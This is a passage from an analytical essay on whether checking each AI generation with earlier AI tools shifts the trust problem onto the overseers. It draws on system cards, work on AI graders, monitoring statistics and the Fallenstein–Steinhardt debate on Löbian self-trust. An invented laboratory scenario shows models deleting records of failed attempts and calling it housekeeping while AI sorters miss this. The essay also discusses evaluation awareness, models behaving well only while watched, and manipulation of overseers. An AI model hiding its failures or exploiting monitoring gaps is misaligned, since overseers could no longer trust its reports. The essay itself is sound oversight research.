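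Real release decisions may not involve a vote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how the company decided which safeguards the model needed. Three teams tested for specific dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. A fourth team reviewed and criticised the report, and then the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. One could describe this as a group agent or as two people with many advisers. Either way, the decision depends on what the report contains, and therefore on whatever produced the findings.

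### What the relocation claim requires

Three conditions are easy to run together when people say that an overseer includes its tools:

- **Dependence:** the verdict depends on the tool, so that a different output from the tool could have led to a different verdict.
- **No independent check:** people cannot find out whether the tool's output is right without relying on the same tool, or on another that is likely to share its faults.
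- **Entry:** if people approve the new model, it becomes part of the overseer that makes the next check.

The claim that oversight relocates the problem requires the staff's verdict to depend on the tool. If they would reach the same verdict whatever the tool produced, replacing it would not change the overseer in any way that matters. But dependence alone means only that the tool must be reliable, like any other instrument. A laboratory could test its reliability once, and the result would hold for as long as the tool and its use stayed the same.

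Entry means that the check itself changes the instrument. Weak relocation requires only that the overseer changes in some way that affects its verdicts and that people can't foresee in detail. New testing software from an outside supplier could meet that requirement, but then the new trust problem would come from the purchase, and the laboratory could avoid it by keeping the old software. With entry, the problem comes from the checks. People adopted them to avoid relying on a chain of AI successors, but each approval makes people rely on the chain a little more.

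The condition that no independent check is possible determines whether a laboratory that uses such tools can avoid relocating the problem of trust. If the staff can check the tool's output and do so thoroughly, they will catch its errors, and their verdict no longer depends on it. If they can check but don't, perhaps because the release date is close, relocation still occurs, because their verdict depends on the tool as much as if checking were impossible. More time would solve that problem, but it won't help if they really can't check.

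Many real cases probably lie in between, because people can check some outputs and not others. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends that developers validate AI graders against human experts. This check is independent when the experts can grade the answers without help. It gives less assurance about answers that are too long or difficult for them, which are the ones for which a laboratory most needs an AI grader.

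None of the three conditions includes being a single agent. Demski and colleagues don't require it either, because trust as they define it can also hold between different agents. A committee can therefore decide whether it trusts its successor without first settling whether they are the same committee.

Whether a group counts as one agent still matters in one respect. A committee that can't agree on whether to change its successor neither trusts nor distrusts it in this sense, although each member may individually trust or distrust it.

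The same paper leaves hardware out of its description of an agent as long as the hardware reliably runs the software as written. A laboratory could treat its tools similarly, leaving a tool out of its account of the overseer while it has strong reasons to think the tool passes on information faithfully, and including it once those reasons are in doubt. The boundary would then depend on what the laboratory knows about the tool, which seems more useful for deciding what to include than a boundary at a person's skin or at the edge of the organisation.

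Strong relocation requires a different and stricter kind of unity, in which each overseer's approvals follow from a single set of axioms. The earlier and later overseers still need not be one agent, because the Löbian obstacle already arises between two separate agents that use the same proof system. A group that meets List and Pettit's standard only has to keep its judgments reasonably consistent on the questions that come before it. Proving that people and their tools form one agent would therefore not establish strong relocation, and weak relocation could still hold if they don't.

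### A microscope, a checklist, an earlier model and an institution

The conditions come apart in practice, as four cases illustrate.

| Case | Does the verdict depend on it? | Can people check it independently? | Do approvals change the next overseer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microscope | Yes | Yes, by calibration | No |
| Fixed checklist | Yes | Largely, though gaps are hard to see | No |
| Earlier model that reviews test results | Yes, if people don't read the results themselves | In part, by sampling | Yes, if the new model takes over the reviewing |
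| Institution that replaces its staff | Yes | In part, from the staff's record | Yes, through hiring |

A pathologist can't see cancer cells without a microscope, so her diagnosis depends on it. She can still check the microscope by looking at a slide engraved with lines a known distance apart, or by examining the sample under a colleague's microscope. Her diagnosis also doesn't alter the lens, so the microscope works the same way for the next patient.

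Suppose a workshop uses its current microscopes to inspect the lenses for its next ones. The lenses that pass will be used in the next inspection, and a flaw in today's lens might hide the same flaw in tomorrow's. This satisfies entry as fully as any AI case does. But the workshop has no lasting problem, because the engraved slide is independent of the microscopes and will expose a lens that distorts. Entry is therefore much less worrying where people have an independent standard.

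A fixed checklist is the closest equivalent in ordinary work to Milawa's protected layer, the part of the theorem prover that no replacement can alter. The staff's verdict depends on the checklist, because they may never look for a fault it doesn't mention. But anyone can read it and argue about what is missing, and approving a model doesn't change the list.

The wording of a checklist can stay fixed while its application changes, particularly if an AI applies it. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether an AI's response breaks a rule. In one of its examples, a response tells a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without advising them to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged this response against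 a single rule about regulated advice, but found none when it judged the response against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long set of rules for AI behaviour that includes this one.

Such inconsistencies almost always made the verdict more lenient, and in every model tested they became more common as the set of rules grew. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training it further and writing clearer rules did. A laboratory that lets a model apply its checklist may therefore change the standard by replacing the model, or just by adding rules to the list. A single model can also fail the consistency that List and Pettit ask of a committee, since its verdict on the whole set did not match its verdict on one of the rules.

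Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on all of Anthropic's current cybersecurity tests that the company could no longer use them to track progress. The model had also roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. The company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully do the job. That may well have been better evidence. But it replaced the fixed part of the overseer with human judgment, which people form partly by working with the models they are judging.

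An earlier model reviewing a new model's test results is the closest case to what the relocation claim describes. The staff can read a sample of the results themselves and learn something about the rest. If they approve the new model and give it the reviewing work, it will review the next model's results. The new model becomes part of the overseeing agent only if it is given that work. A laboratory could instead release the new model to customers and keep the old one as its reviewer, though newer models' work may become increasingly hard for the old one to assess.

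Ideally, a laboratory would test a model separately for reviewing, since a good assistant for customers may be a poor reviewer. No such test seems to exist for the wider work of alignment research, which includes studying and testing other models. The alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no agreement on what would be good enough. So a laboratory may let a model do this work based on evidence collected for another purpose.

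An institution can meet all three conditions to some degree without any AI. Suppose a drug regulator's entire staff changes over thirty years. The present inspectors choose many of their successors but can't check decisions those successors haven't made yet. In that sense, institutions have always faced weak relocation. Patients want to know whether the regulator's present judgments are sound, and don't care whether it counts as the same agent as thirty years ago.

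The regulator does have one advantage over the AI laboratory. It approves drugs in one procedure and hires inspectors in another, so a bad drug may harm patients but has no role in reviewing the next drug. A laboratory that reuses its models as reviewers combines the two decisions, and it can undo some of the damage by separating them.

### How far overseers already include AI

Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 card that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. This goes further than entry, because the model was helping with the check before people had approved it. Letting it work on the testing software was in effect an earlier approval, made with less evidence.

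Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure its abilities. It also warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not consider the risk of such influence significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is weaker to the extent that the search for evidence ran on software the model had helped to repair. It still has some weight because outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also examined the model.

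Opus 4.6 then helped to judge a successor, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in an outside digest of the newer model's system card, Opus 4.6 was one of the judges that scored Mythos Preview's proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, and it worked elsewhere in the evaluation as a grader and transcript reviewer. Grading olympiad proofs is a fairly safe use because mathematicians can check the marks, but transcript reviews are harder to check in full when there are thousands of them.

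AI also helps look for the faults. Transformer describes agents built by Anthropic that try to design evaluations, attack new models to find their weaknesses and run open-ended investigations of them, all with many limitations. When such an agent chooses the tests, people may verify every result it reports and still not know which tests it missed.

In other cases, AI helps people judge how far they can rely on the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. On 43% of the transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a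 concrete choice it made. cheema takes the judge to be a model. If so, people who read this figure depend on one model to assess how far they can trust another model's test results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in a chapter about the danger that Claude models are misaligned. People can use such a review without depending on Claude's judgement, because any objection they can verify is useful whoever made it. They would become dependent if they treated a favourable review as a reason for confidence. The chapter also argues from experience with earlier Anthropic models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones, so past verdicts affect the present one even where no past model takes part.

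In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company worked from Slack messages and other internal records. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, and it led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

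Anthropic notes in its post on the index that its own models made these ratings. People who want to know how much of the work they have handed to Claude therefore depend partly on Claude's ratings, although they could rate a sample of the records themselves and compare. The index covers research in general and doesn't give Claude's share of the safety checks. Computing figures give a rough hint about safety work as a whole. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and about 12% of its computing power for AI-driven research. If the two figures are comparable, AI drove about twice as large a share of safety computing as of research computing overall. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of how much a laboratory focuses on safety.

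The clearest numbers concern the monitoring of AI agents working inside the company, of which there were about 30,000 at any one time in August. An automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. A second system analyses the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people, or one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. This monitoring is separate from the decision to release a model, but it affects what staff know about how Claude behaves during real work. Staff can read the 50 cases to judge whether they deserved attention, but to find out what the software missed, they would have to read transcripts it did not send them.

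## The argument that oversight relocates the problem

Nobody seems to have published the full argument for the relocation claim. Its parts turn up separately, in forum discussions, in work on self-modifying AI and in recent writing on oversight. They fit together as follows:

1. A composite overseer makes each check.
2. By approving a successor, it changes the overseer that will make the next check.
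3. Today's overseer cannot predict the later overseer's verdicts, so it needs a general reason to trust them.
4. Because the later overseer is its own successor, that reason is a form of self-trust.

If all four premises are true, people who check every generation of AI have to answer the same question about themselves that they hoped the AI would not have to answer. This is a reconstruction of the argument, and someone who accepts one premise may reject the others.

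*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes close to the premise about composite overseers. It claims that most alignment schemes implicitly depend on aligned helper systems that help people train or validate the main one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) includes the idea that approvals change the overseer. It says that people lose the skill to oversee a system as they hand work over to it. Fallenstein holds the premise about prediction. She argued in 2013 that someone who approves the first AI in a long chain can't reason in detail about the last one, which a much smarter AI will have designed, and has to rely on general principles about how the chain came to be. Demski supplies the link to self-trust, which he calls the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. He and Fallenstein were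 writing about AIs that change themselves, so applying their points to a committee is part of the reconstruction.

A reader on an alignment forum came closest to stating the conclusion, in response to a post that proposed training an agent against an evaluator, a second program that scores the agent's work. The reader asked how such schemes do more than replace the problem of aligning one system with the problem of aligning a system made of two. The proposer replied that people know how to align the agent to the evaluator, because the evaluator runs on a computer. They would then try to align the evaluator to what they really want, using a fixed set of good examples and a growing set of bad ones that the agent supplies as it improves. This division is sensible, but it largely concedes the reader's point, because success now depends on the evaluator, which learns partly from the agent it is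 supposed to judge.

In two December 2018 posts listed on the topic page *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai warned researchers against assuming that humans are safe and arguing by induction from there. In that argument, each more powerful AI is safe when a team of humans trains it and adds it to the team. The induction needs a sound starting point, which Dai doubted, and a step that works every time. The relocation argument also casts doubt on the step, because each added AI changes the team that trains the next one.

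### Three generations at an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory builds three models in turn. Before releasing Model 1, its reviewers read all 400 test transcripts themselves. The model behaves well, so they approve it for customers and also use it to sort transcripts in the next round of tests. Model 1 is slightly too lenient as a sorter, and marks a transcript as harmless if the model under test gives a polite reason for what it did. The reviewers don't know this because they tested only how Model 1 answers questions, not how it sorts.

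The tests of Model 2 produce 40,000 transcripts. Model 1 picks out the 200 that look most worrying, and the reviewers read those. In 1% of all transcripts, Model 2 deletes the record of a failed attempt and says it was tidying up, but Model 1 selects none of these. The reviewers find some minor faults, have them fixed and approve Model 2. Model 2 then takes over the sorting and drafts a handbook for new reviewers that describes deleting records of failed attempts as ordinary housekeeping.

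By the time Model 3 is ready, half the reviewers have learned the job from the handbook. Model 3 deletes its failed attempts in 5% of the transcripts. Model 2 rarely selects these transcripts for human review, and when one does reach a new reviewer, she mistakes the deletions for routine housekeeping and moves on. The laboratory therefore releases a model that hides its failures, although the reviewers of Model 1 would have refused to release it.

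Each verdict was reasonable given what the reviewers saw. Their mistake was making Model 1 a sorter at the first approval. To justify that, they needed a general reason to believe that whatever they approved with Model 1's help would be safe, even without knowing which models those would be, but their evidence covered a different skill.

Reading 200 transcripts chosen at random would probably have been enough to catch the fault in Model 2, since the reviewers would have had about an 87% chance of seeing at least one deletion. For a fault in one transcript out of 10,000, the chance falls to about 2%, so random reading works well only against fairly common faults. It would also have helped less with Model 3. A random 200 would have contained about ten deletions, but a reviewer trained on the handbook could have read all ten without objecting. Random sampling protects the laboratory against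 a bad sorting tool as long as the reviewers can still recognise a fault.

*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a chain meant to avoid such surprises. Each simulated version of a researcher (Yudkowsky is the example) builds and checks a more capable version that covers twice as many months. If every step is small, the checker mainly has to worry that the next version is faking good behaviour, since little else would make it act very differently after the test. That may be right about sudden changes, but in the invented laboratory the standard moves without anyone faking anything, because each change looks small to the people who have already accepted the last one.

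*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Sotala and Altair, describes Stuart Armstrong's older proposal, from 2007, which gives the whole chain to AIs. People come to understand and trust a first AI, which verifies a second, more advanced one, and so on upwards. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and restarts from scratch. If the chain breaks invisibly, "we're probably doomed". Human checks at every link are supposed to make a break visible. In the laboratory, people inspected every link but still could not see the break, because it affected their own view of the evidence.

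### Reasoning that designers use and would deny the AI

Fallenstein's dispute with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, shows why it matters whether the overseer's reason is called a form of self-trust. In 2013 Steinhardt doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. People predict their own behaviour well enough, he said, and computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. An AI that wanted to change itself safely could require a proof that each proposed change is safe.

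Fallenstein replied that this was where MIRI had started. She explained that the proposal seemed safe to Steinhardt because the AI accepts only changes it has proved safe, so whatever it turns into will be safe. She considered this good reasoning, but it moves from "the AI has proved it" to "it is true", a step the AI itself cannot take because of Löb's theorem. Steinhardt had agreed that an AI could not approve a successor merely because the successor would act only on proofs, but in her view he was making the same inference about the AI.

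Steinhardt wasn't convinced that he was relying on it. He answered that the proof in his scheme has to deal with the particular change, and the AI can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, the AI could divide all the states of the world into a limited number of groups and list every move between groups that the new program might cause, including some that may never happen. A computer can then check everything this simplified picture allows, and if it finds nothing harmful, the program isn't harmful either.

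Fallenstein thought this would work for a program whose details the AI can inspect. In a long chain, however, each program will design the next one and learn about a world that its makers can't fully describe. An early program then has to conclude that the one it is building will reason correctly about the one after that. Steinhardt found the argument too abstract and asked for concrete examples. The ones he knew from his own work on AI and verification counted against it.

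The laboratory's staff might say, "We release only models that pass our review, so the models we release are safe." They can support this with details of a review they have just carried out. But when they extend the claim to reviews they will hold after a new model has taken over the sorting, they are making Fallenstein's inference about their own successor. It is then hard to see why an AI with an equally good record shouldn't make the same inference about its successor. Being human doesn't make the inference any sounder, so the case for human checks has to rest on people having a better record or on outsiders being able to check them.

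Steinhardt's answer also applies here. The staff can choose tools that are easy to test, such as a sorter whose selections they can compare with their own on a few thousand old transcripts. Another participant in the debate, who worked on programming language theory, explained that specialists in that field often exclude hard cases by designing languages in which nobody can write them. As a result, they analyse less than the full range of programs. A laboratory that accepted only tools it could test thoroughly would face a similar trade-off, since it might have to reject the most capable reviewer available.

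Fallenstein also conceded that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the Löbian obstacle, but she worried that it can't provide enough confidence. She expected that someone who ran as a computer program and kept modifying his own mind by careful but imperfect reasoning would end up with different values, or stop early because he couldn't be sure enough of the next change. In the interview with MIRI, she allowed that a human might succeed, but thought he would probably do so by proving theorems and having a computer check them. Steinhardt accepted, with some hedges, that he took human reasoning as a sign that there are other, similar kinds of reliable reasoning that avoid the obstacle. So neither of them held that a committee of people would run into it. They disagreed about how sure one has to be at each step, which depends partly on how many steps there are.

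### Whether people need help to judge

The argument's first premise may be false if judging is much easier than building. Many people who could never find a proof can follow one line by line. Perhaps reviewers can likewise recognise bad behaviour in models far more capable than they are, without relying on any AI for their verdicts.

The invented laboratory illustrates why this is only a partial escape. Reviewers can depend on tools because there is too much material to read, even when none of it is difficult. Any competent reviewer could have judged a deletion in a minute, but the reviewers didn't have time to read all 40,000 transcripts, so they needed Model 1.

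In other tasks, judging is not clearly easier than doing. One alignment researcher has used manipulation as an example. An attacker can write many messages and send the one that seems most likely to work. To recognise that message as manipulative, a defender has to predict its effect on the reader about as well as the attacker did. A review committee that reads a model's account of its own behaviour would be in the defender's position if the model had learned which accounts satisfy committees.

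A helper that performs well in ordinary use may not be enough either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, so another system that searches for a helper's weak points may well find some. The paper's most promising remedy is fault-tolerant alignment, meaning schemes that still work when the helpers are vulnerable. Research on making helpers robust has attracted far more attention but made only modest progress. A fault-tolerant scheme would weaken the basis of the relocation argument, because a verdict that stays correct when a helper fails doesn't depend on that helper being trustworthy. But FAR.AI says fault tolerance needs more work before anyone can rely on it.

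### Whether the people stay the same

The same people may keep approving releases as models are replaced. On this objection, the human part of the overseer stays the same, and its verdicts remain reliable however often the tools change.

A commenter under Demski's call for collaborators preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes while the AI it trains becomes very powerful, because that might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with the desired properties. Demski was more pessimistic. He replied that as long as nobody knows what kind of algorithm training has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The commenter answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would imply that any such agents were well contained.

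The same question comes up about people. A laboratory can keep the same release rules and authorised signatories for years while what those people know and find odd changes.

The World Economic Forum piece describes one way this happens. The more capable a system is, the more work people give it, and the less they practise the judgement that oversight requires. They gradually lose first-hand command of the work and become less able to notice when the system is wrong. Better models can therefore lead to worse oversight without anyone intending it or the models misbehaving. A laboratory could test whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them review a batch of transcripts with known faults, without AI, every few months.

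Wei Dai raises a more basic concern than skill, which is that AI could change what people value. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and he sees no reason why human values should be exempt. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of the human to "a really badly designed AI" that counts as safe only because it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Even an AI whose real goal is to help could take people outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer options that are hard to resist, like a stronger form of social media addiction. If people ask it for moral arguments, it could produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

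The model in Dai's examples would pass human checks, because reviewers look for dishonesty or harmful intentions and it has neither. The damage comes from months of honest cooperation between the model and the people who will judge its successor. Dai thought deliberate manipulation would be worse still, because an attacker can easily test whether the target has accepted a new value, while a defender has no clear way to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

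Several researchers replied to Dai. One thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange, and such reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But he said both can err in the same direction, especially when people want something to be true, and he doubted that this safeguard would hold against a much stronger persuader. The same researcher also hoped to train the people who supervise AI out of these weaknesses. That would help, but it would also change the overseers, and someone would have to judge whether the training had worked.

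Dai's remedy shows how hard it is to keep a human overseer fixed. He imagined people whose brains run as simulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with company and protection from manipulation and bewildering novelty. Since running them would take too much computing power, he suggested giving an AI the ultimate goal of serving these idealised people and advising it to learn from actual people for the time being. If the actual people became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them. The chain would have a fixed reference point, but nobody could ask the idealised people whether the AI had understood them.

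The second premise holds even if the people never change. The reviewers who approved Model 2 were the same people as before, with the same skills and values, yet a change of sorting tool was enough to mislead them. Reviewers who have not changed are still valuable, because they can discover a bad tool by reading a random sample. Once they have changed too, the laboratory loses its most natural way of noticing that the tool is bad.

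### Whether each check can start afresh

Today's overseer may not need to trust later verdicts. It decides about the current model, and whoever is in charge next year can decide about the next one. If a check has no bearing on later checks, the third premise fails.

Whether to release a model can depend on how good the next check will be. Suppose a release is worth 2 units of benefit, a serious hidden fault would cause a loss of 100 units, and the staff put the chance of such a fault at 5%. Let *c* be the chance that the next check would catch the fault before it does any harm. The expected loss is then 5% × (1 − *c*) × 100, or 5 × (1 − *c*) units, which is less than the benefit only if *c* is greater than 60%. So the staff have to estimate how good the next check will be before they can decide. If the chance of a fault were only 1%, the expected loss would be at most 1 unit, and they could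 release the model without trusting the next check at all.

Laboratories that say they will watch a model after its release and withdraw it if necessary are in the first of these situations. They accept some doubt now because they expect to correct mistakes later. But *c* may depend on the approval. If the model becomes part of the next overseer, a fault in the model can cause the overseer to miss that same fault. In the invented laboratory, the reviewers might have put *c* at 80%, based on how many faults they caught when they read everything, but for polite deletions it was close to zero after they handed the sorting to Model 1.

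Fallenstein made a similar distinction within a single AI. In the MIRI interview, she found it plausible that an AI might adopt a new image-processing method because it had worked in experience, since the AI could recover from a mistake there. She thought this approach unsuitable for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals. By the same reasoning, a laboratory can be fairly relaxed about a model that answers customers and stricter about one that reviews successors, because errors in reviewing make other errors harder to find.

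A fresh check also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the AI being checked. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a scenario in which AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. A researcher still has to approve each deployment, but she can't keep up with the work, and she wouldn't know if the agents were making up safety results. Each approval is a new decision, but it still depends on what the agents have told her.

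Armstrong's rule of starting again from scratch provides a better fresh check, because the new first AI must always be one that people can understand. As TerminalAwareness and colleagues explain, this sacrifices a lot of potential progress, since each AI may improve on its maker only as far as its maker can follow, and development takes longer. A laboratory could take the less drastic step of keeping its original handbook and a few reviewers who have never worked with the newer models, and asking them to repeat part of each check. These reviewers would probably have objected to Model 3. If they also agree with the regular staff most of the time, today's overseer has some evidence about the later overseer that doesn't depend on the later overseer's tools.

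### Which premises lead to which kind of relocation

Let Oₙ be the overseer at one check and Oₙ₊₁ the overseer at the next. By Vinge's principle, Oₙ can't go through the later verdicts one by one, so the general reason it needs has this form:

For every model M, if Oₙ₊₁ approves M, then M is safe.

Strong relocation follows if Oₙ has to prove this sentence and both overseers approve a model only when they have proved, in the same theory, that it is safe. Oₙ then faces the Löbian obstacle, just as an AI does when its successor uses the same proof system.

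Weak relocation follows if Oₙ only needs the sentence to be probable enough for the decision. It then has to estimate P(M is safe, given that Oₙ₊₁ approves M), and no theorem rules this out. Suppose 90% of candidate models are safe, and the later overseer approves 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. An approved model then has a nearly 98% chance of being safe. If a new tool hides most faults, so that the overseer approves 80% of the unsafe models, that chance drops to about 91%, barely above the 90% for models released without a check, though the reviewers might feel equally confident in both cases.

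Each premise therefore has a modest reading and a demanding one.

| Premise | What weak relocation needs | What strong relocation needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A composite overseer makes each check | The verdict depends on the tools | Every approval rests on a proof in one theory |
| Approval changes the next overseer | The change can affect later verdicts | The next overseer uses the same theory or a stronger one |
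| Today's overseer can't predict later verdicts | It can't foresee them in detail | It can't examine in advance every proof that the next overseer might find |
| The reason for trust is self-trust | Well-founded confidence, which comes in degrees | A proof that whatever the next overseer proves is true |

The readings in the middle column fit the invented laboratory, which could avoid weak relocation by making any of the first three false. It could read enough transcripts without AI that the verdict no longer depends on the sorter, keep released models out of the reviewing, or use only tools whose effect on verdicts it can work out beforehand. The premise about self-trust is harder to deny on its modest reading, though people who think their judgement has earned their confidence will not see it as much of a problem.

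The right-hand column describes an automatic proof checker that approves its own replacement, not a committee. A laboratory that used formal proof for part of its work would face the logical obstacle only in that part. Fallenstein's position lies between the two columns. She agreed that the theorem does not apply to people, but she wanted near-certainty at every step and knew of no way to reach it except formal proof. If she is right about the standard, the laboratory's random samples and veteran reviewers will not meet it, and weak relocation would be almost as serious an obstacle as strong relocation. But if a later check can usually repair a mistake, the laboratory needs much less than near-certainty.

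## The reply that people trust their judgment on evidence

Christiano doubts that trust in successors needs a special theory. In his essay on stable self-improvement, hosted on Arbital, he treats the decision to build a successor as an ordinary estimate under uncertainty, and he expects an AI that reasons as well as people to make that estimate as well as they would. By the same reasoning, if human overseers can judge from evidence how reliable their own later judgment will be, human checks may still relocate the problem, but people have some practice at solving the relocated version.

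### A successor's value as one more estimate

Suppose an agent, A, shares people's values and estimates any quantity as well as they would. A is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B may be a new design, or A itself after further observations. Christiano regards the value of that outcome as another empirical quantity for A to estimate. As long as A's estimates are not predictably too high or too low, A will give B's existence the right weight in its plans.

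Suppose A believes that a successor, B, would do 10 units of good if it worked as intended and 40 units of harm if it didn't. At a 90% chance of working, the expected value is 9 − 4 = 5 units, and A should build it. If further tests lower the chance to 75%, the expected value is 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 units, and A should not. To decide, A needs a roughly accurate probability that B will work as intended, not a proof that B's conclusions will be true.

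Christiano responds to the worry that A might be careless by saying that an agent with accurate beliefs and the right values strikes the right balance between reliability and efficiency by definition. He takes more seriously the possibility that A correctly refuses every risky change while less careful competitors get ahead. But he thinks a human-level AI could work out how to make successors reliable when the time comes, and he suspects that starting that work early doesn't help very much.

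A mistake about what counts as good reasoning might also become permanent. If the first AI rejects a pattern of reasoning that people accept, it will see that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that an effective reasoner provisionally accepts whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, arithmetic included. He thinks the history of logic supports this view, because people have argued over the rules of reasoning and developed them to fit the facts.

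This reply is less reassuring about patterns of reasoning that no prediction tests. A review committee that thinks a model's private reasoning is irrelevant to its safety will tend to hire reviewers who agree. They will discover their mistake if ignoring the reasoning makes them mispredict how models behave, but not if it only makes them miss faults that stay hidden.

The argument assumes that A's estimates are not predictably wrong, but human overseers estimate some things well and others badly. So the argument is compatible with weak relocation, which holds that the staff need well-founded trust in how they will judge later. If the argument is right, an estimate would be enough, but the staff would still have to find out whether theirs is reliable.

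### Advice that new evidence can overturn

Formal self-trust would allow no exceptions. A reasoner that accepts "if I have proved φ, then φ is true" must accept φ once it has the proof, whatever else it learns, because adding premises never invalidates a deduction. Christiano thinks people clearly have no such axiom and should treat their own judgment like a wise peer's, as evidence that may be strong but can be outweighed by new considerations. A patient who usually believes her doctor stops believing a diagnosis if she learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples. In the same way, she might be 95% sure of most conclusions she reaches after careful thought, but much less sure of one she reached with a high fever.

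Christiano applies this to a sentence, X, that seems designed to break self-trust: "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." Suppose Nora discovers that she gives X a probability of 49%. Since 49% is less than 50%, she has just learned that X is true. If she always deferred to her own judgment, she would have to stay at 49%. On Christiano's account, she changes her mind and starts believing X.

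He compares this to learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y", where Y is any ordinary sentence, such as "it rained in Oslo last night". Nobody would stay at 49% after learning that it had rained. Nora's 49% summed up what she knew before, and now she knows more. Her new information "screens off" the old belief, so once she has it, the old belief gives her no further reason to lean either way. X is odd only because the new information was a fact about her own opinion.

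However, if Nora moves to 99%, she no longer gives X less than 50%. This isn't a problem if X refers to a particular time, such as noon, because X remains true at one minute past and she can then believe it firmly. If X refers to her current probability, no exact number is stable, since any probability below 50% makes X true and any other makes it false. Logical inductors have to make the same narrow exception for sentences about their own prices, and it doesn't affect their trust in their later beliefs on other subjects.

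Oversight could produce a case a little like X. Suppose a model behaves well only while its overseers watch it closely, and they relax once they are confident that it will behave well. Then "This model will behave well" is true only while they don't believe it. They can avoid this by monitoring the model just as closely however confident they become, so that its behaviour no longer depends on what they believe about it.

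Steinhardt's remark that people predict their own behaviour well enough supports the same general view. He thought human reasoning was so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorems that they were an odd place to start. Others in the 2013 discussion were less impressed by human self-prediction. People often misjudge how they will act in a different mood, for example. One participant added that a person who mispredicts his behaviour in one situation makes one mistake, but an agent that misjudges a change to how it makes decisions carries the mistake into every later situation.

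Christiano, who also took part in that discussion, didn't simply side with Steinhardt. He pointed out that people can do something without anybody understanding how they do it. He knew of no formal framework that captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", although he was optimistic that one exists. He similarly admits in his essay that it is still unclear how an agent learns that some source is trustworthy. This is the practical question for a laboratory, since its staff must learn whether they can trust their own later verdicts.

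### A record that the same faculty scores

Philosophers have discussed this question mostly about the senses. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston argued that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it. Someone might go through a thousand of his past observations and find that nearly all were correct. But he must have checked them by looking again, reading an instrument or listening to a witness. He is entitled to his premises only if his senses are reliable, so his argument is circular, though not in the usual sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises.

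Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source was reliable. But people with an unreliable source can argue the same way. For example, a believer in crystal balls could consult the ball about how often it had been right.

Epistemic circularity affects every basic source of belief, including the reasoning with which a mathematician follows a proof. It is therefore no special objection to human overseers, and anyone who rejected their judgment because of it would also have to reject formal proof. Jonathan Vogel described a more specific problem, bootstrapping, in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver believes her fuel gauge without ever checking it against anything else. Each time she looks at it, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After a hundred looks, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time. Stewart Cohen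 raised a closely related problem in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), where someone relies on their colour vision in this way to conclude that it is reliable.

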